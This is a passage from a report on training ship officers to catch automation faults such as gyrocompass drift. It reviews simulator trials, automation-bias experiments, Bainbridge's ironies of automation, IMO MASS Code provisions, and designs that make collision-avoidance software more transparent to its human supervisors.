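| Behavioural | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Technical | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the behavioural video helping and how much from the technical video doing harm. In the 2020 experiment, where nobody received any training, 30% reacted to a gyro drift, the same as the overall rate in the video trial. The comparison is rough, because the earlier drift was three times as fast and the exercise was shorter. But if about 30% of untrained people would have reacted here too, the technical video lowered the rate about as much as the behavioural video raised it. If so, the technical video may have done harm by drawing attention to how capable the equipment is.

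The behavioural video may also have led participants to expect the automation to fail, because they heard about the dangers of trusting automation just before entering the simulator. The researchers acknowledge that the training was still fresh and suggest testing people after an hour, a day or a week. They balanced the two groups by experience but do not report assigning people at random.

Participants found it much harder to deal with the fault than to notice it. All 18 who noticed it called the captain, but only eight switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass, and three of those also asked the engineers to test the steering gear. The researchers counted only these three as having diagnosed the fault correctly, which is a strict standard because switching compasses already stops the ship following the false heading. Of the eight who switched, five had seen the behavioural video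 and three the technical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that future training should focus less on system knowledge and more on reflection, but their figures give little reason to focus less on system knowledge. All three people who noticed the fault after the technical video went on to change compasses, compared with five of the 15 who noticed it after the behavioural video. Three people are too few to show that technical teaching helps with diagnosis, but this result is not a reason to teach less of it.

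Every participant had the same fault, so the trial could not measure needless interventions.

### Questionnaires and opinions

After the exercise, participants answered questions about their ship, the traffic, the alarms and the fault, and were scored out of nine. Those who had missed the drift scored slightly higher on average than those who had noticed it, though the difference was not statistically significant. A college using only this quiz could not have told who had caught the fault.

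Navigators' opinions can help a college decide what to teach, but they do not show whether the teaching works. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, navigators tried software that suggests turns to avoid collisions. *The rise of digitalisation and automation in the shipping industry* (MacKinnon, Weber and Lundh, 2023) reports that the navigators found it easy to use but "blunt", and that some called it a "buddy" or "co-pilot". The navigators also thought users would need training in its capabilities and risks before they could trust it appropriately. That sounds right, but the study included no training, so it did not test this.

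One of their scenarios would make a good performance test. A ship is overtaking another while a third approaches head-on, 12 miles away. The collision rules call for a turn to starboard in a head-on meeting, but that would take the ship towards shallow water. The software first suggests a turn to port. MacKinnon and colleagues note that this might break the rule, or might be good seamanship because the third ship is still so far away. A navigator who rates the software highly may still be unable to judge whether to accept that turn and explain why.

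### Naval officers and the crystal ball

In the 1990s, American researchers designed critical-thinking training for naval officers who had to decide whether an approaching aircraft meant to attack. As on a merchant ship's bridge, the officers had incomplete and conflicting data and little time. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, based the training on interviews about nine real incidents. It has four steps, known as STEP:

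1. **Story:** build an explanation that covers what should already have happened, what should be happening now and what should come next.
2. **Test:** compare the story with the evidence, and try to explain anything that doesn't fit.
3. **Evaluate:** decide whether the story now needs too many doubtful assumptions. If it does, build another one.
4. **Plan:** prepare for the possibility that the best story is wrong.

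In one of the incidents, an aircraft appeared on radar close to an American ship in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. It flew towards the ship, did not respond to radio warnings and then began to circle. The officer in charge of the ship's defence suspected an attack, but could explain the circling only by assuming the aircraft's radar had broken. The captain thought it was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, making a poor attempt at the triangular pattern that returning aircraft flew to identify themselves.

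Both stories depended on a piece of equipment being broken. But an attacker without radar would be unlikely to circle in plain view, so the captain's story was more plausible. He accepted it, but kept watching the aircraft and had the weapons readied in case he was wrong. The aircraft turned out to be friendly.

The training also includes an exercise for people who are already sure of their answer. The instructor says that an infallible crystal ball has shown the conclusion to be wrong, although all the observations are correct, and asks the trainee to explain how that could be. The instructor then says that the crystal ball has ruled out that explanation too, and the trainee has to find another.

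Officers on the *Manawanui* concluded that their thrusters had failed. The crystal-ball exercise would have required them to assume that the thrusters were working and explain why the ship would not turn. One possible answer is that the autopilot still had control, which an officer could have checked in seconds. That answer is easy to find in hindsight, but the exercise at least makes people look for another explanation.

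Cohen and colleagues also taught officers to use the method only when delay is safe, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unusual or doesn't make sense. Otherwise, they were to act at once.

The researchers tested the training twice. The first study involved 60 officers, with an average of 9.5 years' military service, at a naval school in Newport, Rhode Island. Forty of them had 90 minutes of training. The other 20 heard a lecture on problem-solving and discussed difficulties in their own jobs. Later the same day, all 60 worked through a simulated scenario that paused three times for written questions.

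Trained officers listed an average of 1.4 pieces of evidence against a given conclusion at each pause, compared with 0.9 in the other group. They also made contingency plans about twice as often (13% versus 6%). The researchers compared the officers' judgments in two scenarios with those of the retired naval officer who had designed them. In one scenario, 77% of trained officers agreed with him, compared with 43% of the other group. In the other scenario, training made no difference to agreement.

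In the second study, 35 officers from all the services received about four hours of training, with more realistic practice, as part of a two-week series of sessions. The number of conflicting pieces of evidence they listed rose from 1.6 before training to 2.6 after. As in the first study, agreement with the expert rose in only one of two scenarios, from 60% to 81%, and the rise was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator.

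The written questions required officers to list conflicting evidence and alternative explanations, so the results show what officers could do when asked, but not whether they would do it unprompted. The people who developed the training also evaluated it.

The training may have improved accuracy simply by making officers slower to see an enemy. In the first study's scenario where accuracy improved, the aircraft might have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more likely to judge it hostile, while the expert favoured offering help, so slowness to see an enemy would have raised scores without improving judgment. If that were the whole effect, results in the other scenario might also have changed. They didn't, but two scenarios are too few to settle the question.

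In both studies, trainees rated the training 3.7 out of 5 on average, and just over 70% rated it positively. The second course was more than twice as long, used simulators for practice and produced clearer gains in reasoning, yet its ratings were no higher. Colleges that judge a course mainly by feedback forms may therefore miss differences in how much trainees learn.

In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues later tested such training with army officers and found that it did not lower their confidence in their evaluations or make them oversensitive to new information. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that the training would make seafarers doubt everything, though assessing a battlefield is very different from deciding whether to override an autopilot.

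### Meeting a failure during training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), the Berlin researchers Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully after seeing it fail. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

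The researchers warned all 24 students (one of whom they later excluded) that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half also faced two faults that the aid failed to report. For the other half, it reported every fault correctly. The test followed in the same session and lasted 100 minutes.

The aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had met missed faults in training. Three faults later the aid missed another one, and this time the groups were almost equal, at 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned had probably learned from the first miss what they had not learned from the warning.

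The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of all the students accepted it and ordered the wrong repair, with roughly equal numbers from each group. Students who had seen the aid miss faults had learned to watch the system when the aid reported nothing, but not to check its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite pattern. False diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them look more carefully when the aid reported nothing.

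A larger experiment examined how long the effect lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested 88 engineering students on a similar simulation. Half received one false diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had received the early false diagnosis followed the final one, compared with nine of the other 44. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in 20 (Fisher's exact test).

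Nearly all of the benefit came from students who worked for only half an hour before the final test:

| Time before the final false diagnosis | Followed it, with an earlier failure | Followed it, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 2 hours | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

The numbers are too small to show that the effect faded, and the students' checking suggests that some of it lasted. Those who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. The gap did not close over the two hours, but that is much shorter than a four-month contract at sea.

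Five of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have exposed it. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned the students immediately afterwards and concluded that most of these five had not properly taken in what they saw. An instructor who gives marks for opening the right display would have passed all five. Asking trainees what the reading was and what it meant would catch this failure to understand the readings.

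### Teaching people about automation bias

Describing these errors to trainees would be cheaper than staging them. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a test of this approach with 144 American students, who flew a simplified flight simulation alone or in pairs. A monitoring aid prompted them to respond to events. On six occasions it gave no prompt when it should have, and on six others it gave wrong advice. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always accurate.

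One group of students learned that they could check the aid's advice, and a second learned that they must. A third group was also told to check it, and learned how people come to rely too much on such aids, which two errors result, and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every piece of advice.

Out of six pieces of wrong advice, students in the first group followed an average of 3.84, those in the second 3.31 and those in the third 2.59. Only the explanation of the errors made a statistically significant difference. Students who had heard about the problem in the same session still followed 43% of the wrong advice.

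Students also missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to report, and neither the instructions, the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a significant difference. The second person was also busy with multiplication problems, so a lookout with no other duties might still help. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports the same pattern, but it appears to be the journal version of this experiment, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

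The three experiments with students found different effects on the two errors:

| Training | Missing a fault that the aid did not report | Following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of both errors (Skitka) | No significant change | 2.59 of 6, against 3.84 |
| Practice with unreported faults (Bahner and colleagues) | 18% on the first occasion, against 80% | No change |
| One earlier false diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Not measured | 4.5%, against 20.4% |

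The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, stating that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people in every trained group still made errors. But a fall from 20% to 4.5% would still be useful to a college if it lasted.

The results are harder to reconcile with the Newcastle trial, in which a five-minute talk seemed to help people notice an unreported fault. In the experiments with students, warnings and explanations had little effect on whether people missed such faults. The difference between the Newcastle groups may have come largely from the technical video making people less alert. Alternatively, seafarers, who already know what a drifting ship looks like, may make better use of a reminder than students who have just learned the task. A trial that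 included an untrained group of seafarers would help to decide between these explanations.

### Critical-thinking courses in general education

Far more research exists on teaching critical thinking in schools and colleges. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) combined studies at all levels of education and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations on tests of critical thinking. The average student who took part would therefore score higher than about 62% of those who did not. The results varied widely between studies. Critical thinking could be taught effectively either on its own or within a subject, which suits a college that wants to state general principles within its navigation course.

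Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring stood out as methods. Programmes that combined all three had an average gain of 0.57, according to Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a German service that summarises research for teachers. Good simulator training is already similar, with a realistic exercise, a debrief and an experienced officer as a coach. However, the comparison is between different programmes, and those with mentoring may also have had smaller classes or keener teachers.

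A comparison group also matters, because the teaching looked more effective in studies with weaker designs. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reports an average gain of 0.39 in studies that only tested the same students before and after a course, 0.33 in studies that compared groups formed without random assignment, and 0.30 in true experiments.

One reason may be that students improve anyway. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that critical thinking improves substantially during a normal college education, and that efforts to teach it across the whole curriculum do not necessarily add to the long-term gain. A maritime college that tests cadets in their first and third years will probably see scores improve whether or not its new module works.

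Some later work is no closer to shipping. *The effects of teaching strategies on learning to think critically* (Oxman, Nsangi and Martínez García, 2024), for example, gathered reviews of teaching in primary and secondary schools to help design lessons on health. The main limitation of all this research for ships is that it measures whether students can find the flaw in an argument given to them in a written test. An officer on watch first has to realise that there is anything to question.

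### Carrying over to new faults, and lasting

Near transfer means applying what you learned to a similar problem, and far transfer means applying it to one that looks quite different. A course can easily demonstrate near transfer without achieving far transfer. *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking*, a post on the Learning and the Brain teachers' blog, discusses a college course whose students got better at spotting four particular reasoning errors. The test problems were structured much like the examples in class, so the blogger considers the result near transfer at best. The study also covered only one teacher, and its students had chosen the course.

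The Berlin experiments are more worrying for ship training because learning did not carry over between two functions of the same device. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault did not become more careful about its diagnoses. If seafarers learn the same way, practice with a false GNSS position may do little to help them question a gyrocompass, and even seeing the AI assistant give false warnings may do little to help them question its "routine" labels.

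The behavioural video, by contrast, covered general habits rather than compasses, yet the people who saw it were better at noticing a compass fault. Both results would make sense if a reminder briefly makes people more alert to everything, while practice has a longer effect on one particular check. The trials did not test this idea directly. If it is right, colleges should have trainees practise each important type of failure, and shipowners could add a short reminder before a difficult passage. Crews would probably soon stop noticing a reminder given before every watch.

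There is even less evidence on how long the effects of training last, though a newly certificated officer may keep watch for months before encountering a false position. The Newcastle participants went straight from the video to the simulator. The first group of naval officers and the students in Berlin and Illinois took their tests on the day of the training. Only the second naval study spread its sessions over two weeks, and even there the test came at most a few days after the training.

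### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A short talk on complacency helps watchkeepers notice a fault minutes later | 15 of 30 seafarers noticed, against 3 of 30 after a technical video | Moderate, but with no untrained group |
| The same talk helps them correct the fault | Five changed compasses, against three | Not shown |
| Meeting a failure in training makes people check for that kind of failure | Experiments with students in Berlin | Moderate for students, weak for seafarers |
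| Meeting one kind of failure protects against another | Students who had practised with missed faults still followed a false diagnosis | Some evidence against |
| Telling people to check is enough | "Must check" made no significant difference, and 80% of warned students missed the first unreported fault | Some evidence against |
| Building and attacking an explanation improves judgment | Naval officers agreed more with an expert in one of two scenarios, in both studies | Weak |
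| Critical-thinking courses raise scores on critical-thinking tests | An average gain of 0.30 standard deviations | Strong, but remote from a ship's bridge |
| Training does not lead to needless challenges | Army officers did not lose confidence or become oversensitive | Very weak |
| The benefits last for months at sea | None of these trials tested it | None |

This evidence gives colleges good reason to include practice with several kinds of failure rather than rely on lectures and warnings. It does not justify promising shipowners that graduates will still be catching faults at the end of their first contract.

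### A trial that would settle more

Several colleges could run a better trial together. They would randomly assign trainees to two groups with the same instructors and the same number of simulator hours. One group would practise with hidden faults and with systems that seem faulty but are working. The other would spend the time on ordinary navigation exercises, so that extra simulator practice could not explain any difference in results.

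The test would take place six months later, after a period at sea, during a refresher course that both groups attend. Trainees would have agreed at the start of the trial that later exercises might contain faults, without knowing when. Each would complete two 30-minute runs in random order. In one, the gyrocompass would drift, a fault neither group had practised. In the other, a real current would push the ship sideways while all the equipment worked. Because a fault in the first run would make trainees more alert in the second, the researchers should also report the first runs separately.

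Assessors would count how many trainees reported the drift before a set deadline, how many corrected it, and how many took over unnecessarily from the working autopilot. They should not know which group a trainee was in.

To see why both errors matter, suppose 30% of the comparison group notice the drift and 10% needlessly take over from the working autopilot, while in the trained group the figures are 50% and 25%. The trained group would be more willing to intervene but slightly worse at telling faulty systems from sound ones. Sensitivity (d′), which measures that ability, would be 0.67 in the trained group and 0.76 in the comparison group. Researchers who counted only the faults caught would wrongly judge the training successful.

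The number of trainees needed depends on the size of the difference that the trial has to detect. For two percentages, written as proportions p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Given the Newcastle results, 30% is a reasonable starting rate for noticing a gyro drift. The 10% rate for needless takeovers is a guess, which should be replaced with a rate measured in a small pilot study.

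| Difference to detect | Trainees tested in each group |
|---|---|
| Noticing the fault rises from 30% to 50% | 91 |
| Noticing the fault rises from 30% to 41% | 293 |
| Needless takeovers rise from 10% to 25% | 97 |
| Needless takeovers rise from 10% to 15% | 683 |

For a fault that 30% of people notice without the training, the second row shows roughly the effect of a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, the average in general education. If training seafarers works no better than that, a trial with 100 people in each group would probably be too small to detect the benefit.

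A hundred trainees in each group would still be enough to detect the larger changes in both errors. If a fifth of the trainees are at sea or have left the industry when the test takes place, the colleges need to recruit 125 for each group, or 250 in all. Testing the remaining 200 would take 200 simulator hours, which is a lot for one college but manageable for five.

Trainees in the same class talk to each other, so the colleges may prefer to assign whole classes rather than individuals. This requires more recruits, because classmates tend to perform alike. With 12 people in a class and a modest correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.05, or 1.55, to about 390.

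The same trainees could also help answer the question that the Newcastle video left open. Just before the test, a randomly chosen half of each group would watch a five-minute reminder about complacency, and the other half would watch nothing. If the reminder helps both groups equally, shipowners could use it cheaply on board. If it helps only the people who had practised with faults, the reminder depends on the training and cannot replace it.

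## What design, manning and authority must supply

Even if a trial succeeds, a tired officer may be a poor safeguard against a software error that occurs once in thousands of hours, however good the training. Owners can also use a training certificate to shift blame onto the officer. After a grounding, the owner can point out that the officer had taken a course on cross-checking, and people may stop asking why the equipment gave so little warning.

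### Bainbridge's objection

Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against relying on human monitors in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and aircraft. She argued that designers who automate because they consider people unreliable also make mistakes themselves, and that they leave people whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

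Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need to be more skilled than usual and less busy. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

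Watching a display is no easier. Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge argued that nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Operators therefore need alarms to detect problems, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

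Bainbridge's last point is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" if a computer has the job because it decides better or faster than people. The monitor cannot check each decision as it happens, only whether the result looks acceptable.

A watch often lasts four hours, far longer than Bainbridge's half hour, but an officer does not spend it staring at one dial. Taking radar fixes is probably easier to keep up than continuous watching, because each fix is a short task with a definite end. Bainbridge's vigilance argument is therefore stronger against telling officers to stay alert than against scheduled checks. The argument about decisions is harder to rebut when software is choosing a path between a dozen ships.

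Bainbridge's argument extends easily to blame, though she did not write about it. Under the MASS Code, IMO keeps a human master responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, so someone can always be blamed when the software is wrong. IMO also expects companies that develop, deploy or operate the software to have mechanisms for accountability, but lets them decide what those are.

### Why crews still need training

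Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely get to practise on them. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

*The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* (2012) similarly concludes from published cases that the more people depend on technology, the more they need well-practised operators as a last line of defence. Published cases cannot show how common such failures are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that many of safety specialists' own solutions depend on variation in how people work, which the specialists often treat as a liability.

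Another reason is practical. A manufacturer can correct a fault in the next version, but the officers of the *Manawanui* had about three minutes to act, and switching off the autopilot would have restored control.

Design can prevent more missed faults than training, however. Suppose 1,000 crews each meet a dangerous fault that sets off no alarm, and that 30% of untrained crews and 50% of trained ones would notice it. If all the crews were untrained, 700 would miss the fault; if all were trained, 500 would. If designers added an alarm that revealed 90% of these faults, and every crew acted on it, those numbers would fall to 70 and 50. Training would still prevent 20 of the 70 remaining misses. Real crews do not always act on alarms, as the first Newcastle experiment showed, so an alarm's benefit also depends on training.

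### What officers need from designers and companies

To question a system usefully, an officer needs to see what it is doing and why, have time to act, be rested, have enough colleagues and be free to challenge a senior. In the Code, IMO asks designers and companies to supply most of this:

| What the officer needs | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visible inputs and reasons | Transparent design (9.13), explainable software (10.4), and clear, timely information on how each task is going (10.7) | How much to show, and when |
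| Time to take over | "Ample time" and enough information to understand the situation (8.7.4), and an override that works soon enough to limit the risk (10.7) | How many minutes |
| Enough people | A crew large enough to respond to emergencies and system failures (14.2) | How many people a given failure needs |
| Rest | A crew large enough to avoid fatigue and allow sufficient rest (14.2) | Whether the legal minimum is sufficient |
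| Permission to challenge a senior | Clear lines of authority (14.2) | How a junior officer should question the master |

Each of these gaps allows an easy but inadequate solution. Saudi Arabia's proposal to add human-automation interaction to the Code might have narrowed some of them, but IMO postponed it until the experience-building phase.

**Visible inputs.** Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot that holds course by using more and more rudder may hide a steering problem until there is no more rudder to use. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to monitor unusual changes in what they control. A display that flags unusual rudder angles would do this for the autopilot.

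**Time.** If an officer needs 15 minutes to build up a picture of the traffic, and two ships are closing at 25 knots, the software has to hand over while they are still more than 6 miles apart. If a sensor fails when they are 3 miles apart, the officer has about seven minutes before the ships meet. Either the officer must already be following the traffic, or the fallback state must keep the ship safe while the officer catches up. The 15-minute figure comes from process plants, so a shipowner should measure how long its own officers need.

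IMO expects flag states and companies to consider degraded states, fallback states and emergencies when they set crew numbers. On a clear night, one officer and a lookout using an AI lookout assistant may cope easily. If the cameras fail in fog, the ship may need a lookout, a helmsman, an officer at the radar and an engineer near the machinery. An owner who has bought the assistant may be tempted to reduce the watch, but a crew sized only for clear nights will be too small when the cameras fail.

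STCW normally requires at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any seven days, which permits a 91-hour working week. The Code could make this worse for masters because it says they should receive alerts at all times. An assistant that sends every false warning to the master's cabin would leave the master too tired to judge the real ones. IMO asks for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, but the company still has to decide which alerts justify waking the master.

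IMO also wants watchkeeping duties designed to keep people attentive. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. On a ship, the officer could plan and carry out turns without the software for part of each watch in open water.

### Experiments on showing the software's reasons

Researchers have tested the first of these needs on navigators. Koen van de Merwe of the classification society DNV and his colleagues studied how to show a supervisor what collision-avoidance software is thinking of doing. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, describe three layers of information on a radar picture:

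- **Decision:** the planned track for the next 18 minutes, and whether the ship intends to give way
- **Analysis:** which ships the software considers a risk, what kind of encounter each one is, and where there is room to turn
- **Inputs:** all the ships detected, and the status of the sensors.

In the main experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret 16 traffic situations with two levels of complexity, using displays with four levels of transparency.

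Navigators understood the situation better when the display showed more, and they did not report a higher mental workload. Heavy constraints on manoeuvring generally made the task harder however much the display showed, although more information cancelled out their effect on comprehension. But navigators took longer to grasp the software's plan when the display included the reasoning behind it. This delay matters little 19 minutes before two ships pass but could matter a great deal with three minutes left, and the researchers advise caution in time-critical uses.

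The team's traffic situations had only one ship on a collision course at a time, and left out bad weather, technical failures and the risk of grounding. The navigators had to interpret the software's plan, but not keep a long watch. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such displays help people understand the software, but not that they help people catch its mistakes.

Other results are mixed. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 earlier articles. The review found signs that people were more aware of the situation when systems disclosed more, but some results depended on the design and on how researchers measured awareness.

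*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator test of similar layers with students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every kind of awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making, possibly because a convincing forecast encourages an officer to wait for it to come true.

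Another approach is to explain why the software chooses one manoeuvre over another. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) used software that gives each possible course and speed penalties for collision risk, breaking the collision rules, leaving the route and other factors, then picks the option with the lowest total. The explanation shows which penalty the chosen manoeuvre reduces most compared with the alternative.

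This method gives the officer only the reasons in favour of the chosen action. Suppose a turn to starboard has a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 4 for leaving the route, while slowing down has penalties of 5 and 2. The system chooses the turn because its total is lower, at 6 against 7, but the explanation includes only the turn's greater passing distance. The officer does not learn that slowing down would keep the ship closer to its route, or that the totals were close.

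Jose and colleagues showed these explanations to four experienced officers, who each accepted or declined the software's plan in four encounters. The explanations seemed to help the officers understand the software's aims and were especially useful when several ships were involved, but they could add to the officers' workload. The researchers suggest that officers might call up explanations when they want them. A study of four people can reveal problems with a design, but it is too small to show that the design improves safety.

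The researchers also assumed that the software knew exactly where every other ship was. If the software misses an unlit boat, that boat adds nothing to either total, and the explanation sounds just as convincing. The explanation is therefore not an independent source, but officers can use it to find out what the software has left out by comparing the ships it has considered with those they can see from the window.

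### How technology moves risk

In September 2026 the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, produced *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward*, the first report from its STEER project on how technology affects seafarers. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, supports the project. *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026), the Institute's release in The Maritime Executive, says that technology frequently shifts risk instead of eliminating it. For example, an AI lookout assistant may find boats that people miss but leave a busy officer to sort the true warnings from the false ones.

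The report draws on academic research, industry evidence, accident investigations and conversations with seafarers. According to The Maritime Executive, a review of 471 casualties from 2005 to 2025 linked 43.1% of them to human factors in equipment or workplace conditions. Technology was the direct cause in 35 cases. Of these, 89% (31 cases) also involved failures of safety management and 77% (27 cases) involved inadequate resourcing, so at least 23 involved both.

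Technology-related casualties involved broken hardware less often than systems that people misused, misunderstood or ignored. The report calls for realistic training and for familiarisation with each ship, but people also misunderstand equipment because its design is confusing. Seafarers complained of inconsistent interfaces, too many alarms and systems that did not suit work on board.

Like the NTSB's figure on gaps in equipment knowledge, these percentages come only from casualties, so they are weak evidence that technology shifts risk. They would be more useful if compared with the same percentages for casualties with other causes. The finding that organisations contribute to technology failures is better supported, because it agrees with the detailed investigations of the *Royal Majesty* and the *Manawanui*.

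The Institute wants seafarers to help design and test equipment. In the Code, IMO asks designers to consider the competence, tasks and working environment of the expected users, and wants remote operators to help validate systems in real conditions, but it includes no matching provision for crews on board. Owners can still invite crews to take part. More evidence should follow, since the Institute has also surveyed seafarers and said in *We call on seafarers worldwide to share their views on technology* that the project would continue for two and a half years.

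### Why a correct doubt may go unspoken

A junior officer who notices a fault still has to tell someone who can act, and that person has to listen. Suppose officers notice half of all faults, report 70% of those they notice, and persuade the master 80% of the time. The master then acts on 28% of all faults. If officers reported 90% of the faults they noticed, the master would act on 36%. To get the same gain from better monitoring, officers would have to notice 64% of faults instead of 50%.

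The best-known evidence on rank comes from aviation. In a 1994 review of 37 major American airline accidents in which crew errors played a part, the NTSB found that in 31 of them crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's errors. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns flying. This may be because first officers find it harder to correct a captain than the reverse, or because captains tend to fly when conditions are difficult.

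Evidence from ships comes mostly from individual cases. On the *Royal Majesty*, for example, the second officer falsely reported a buoy to the master. On the *Manawanui*, anyone who doubted that the steering had failed would have had to tell colleagues during an emergency that they had misread their controls.

The simulator trials barely test whether seafarers will tell a captain on the bridge that the captain is wrong. In the Newcastle video trial, everyone who noticed the fault called the captain, but they were reporting a machine's error to a captain who was absent, which is much easier.

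The Code does not solve the problem either. Clear lines of authority settle who decides, and IMO asks companies to preserve the master's overriding authority. Both are sensible in an emergency, but neither helps a third officer to say that the master has misread the radar. Companies have to give that permission themselves, and they can make it easier to use in three ways:

- **Set a threshold.** If the standing orders say to report any position difference above 0.2 miles, the officer who speaks up is obeying the master instead of challenging the master's judgment.
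- **Ask for evidence.** "What are the buoy's range and bearing?" is harder to answer falsely than "Have you seen the buoy?"
- **Accept mistaken calls.** Many disagreements will turn out to be the officer's own error. A master who mocks one of these calls may not get the next one.

Permission to speak up does not let a junior officer argue indefinitely. The officer should state the observation, the danger and the time left, and suggest an action, so that the master can decide quickly. For example, the officer might say, "The radar puts us 0.3 miles closer to the shore than the chart does. We have four minutes. I suggest we turn to starboard now."

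### Choosing a remedy after a missed fault

When a crew misses a fault, the easiest response is to send the officer on a course, because it costs little and nobody has to admit that the equipment or the crew size was wrong. The following questions make it harder to choose training by default. Several answers may apply to the same incident.

1. **What did the crew have in front of them?** Save the data before anyone discusses fault. On a MASS, IMO expects systems to log automated decisions and keep the data for at least 30 days, so an investigation that starts in the second month may be too late.
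2. **Could the crew have detected the fault from an independent source?** If not, change the equipment.
3. **Was there time to check and act?** If not, arrange for an earlier warning or keep the ship further from danger.
4. **Was a rested person free to make the check?** If not, change the manning or move other work out of the watch.
5. **Would a crew that followed the procedures exactly have caught the fault?** If not, change the procedures.
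6. **Did anyone notice but stay silent, or speak up and get no response?** If so, change how the master and the company handle challenges.
7. **Do other qualified officers catch the same fault in a simulator?** If most do, train the officer who missed it. If most miss it too, try both a clearer display and a short course, and see which helps more.

Suppose the container ship's gyrocompass drifts by 1 degree a minute and the autopilot follows it towards another ship's path. The officer has 10 minutes to notice the drift but doesn't, and the ships avoid a collision only because the other one turns away. The company first proposes a course on complacency.

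The ship's second gyrocompass gave the crew independent evidence, and the officer was rested and had time to look at it. But the standing orders require a comparison of the compasses only once in each four-hour watch. If the timing of that comparison is unrelated to the fault, an officer who follows the orders exactly has a 10 in 240 chance, or about 4%, of making it within the critical 10 minutes and catching the drift.

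The company then simulates the fault for six other officers, and only one notices it. If officers normally caught this fault 80% of the time, a result this poor would happen by chance about one time in 600. So the officer who missed the fault on the ship was not unusually careless.

A comparison every 10 minutes might catch the drift, but it would add 23 checks to each watch. An automatic alarm that sounds when the two gyrocompasses differ by 3 degrees would reveal the drift after three minutes and leave seven minutes to respond. On a MASS, changing the equipment also means reassessing the risks, including whether one more alarm will distract the crew from other alarms.

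The officers still need training, but of a different kind from the company's first idea. They must learn to find out which compass is wrong, switch the autopilot to the other one (the step most people missed in the Newcastle video trial) and check that the ship has steadied. After fitting the alarm and training its officers, the company should run the fault again with people who have not seen it.
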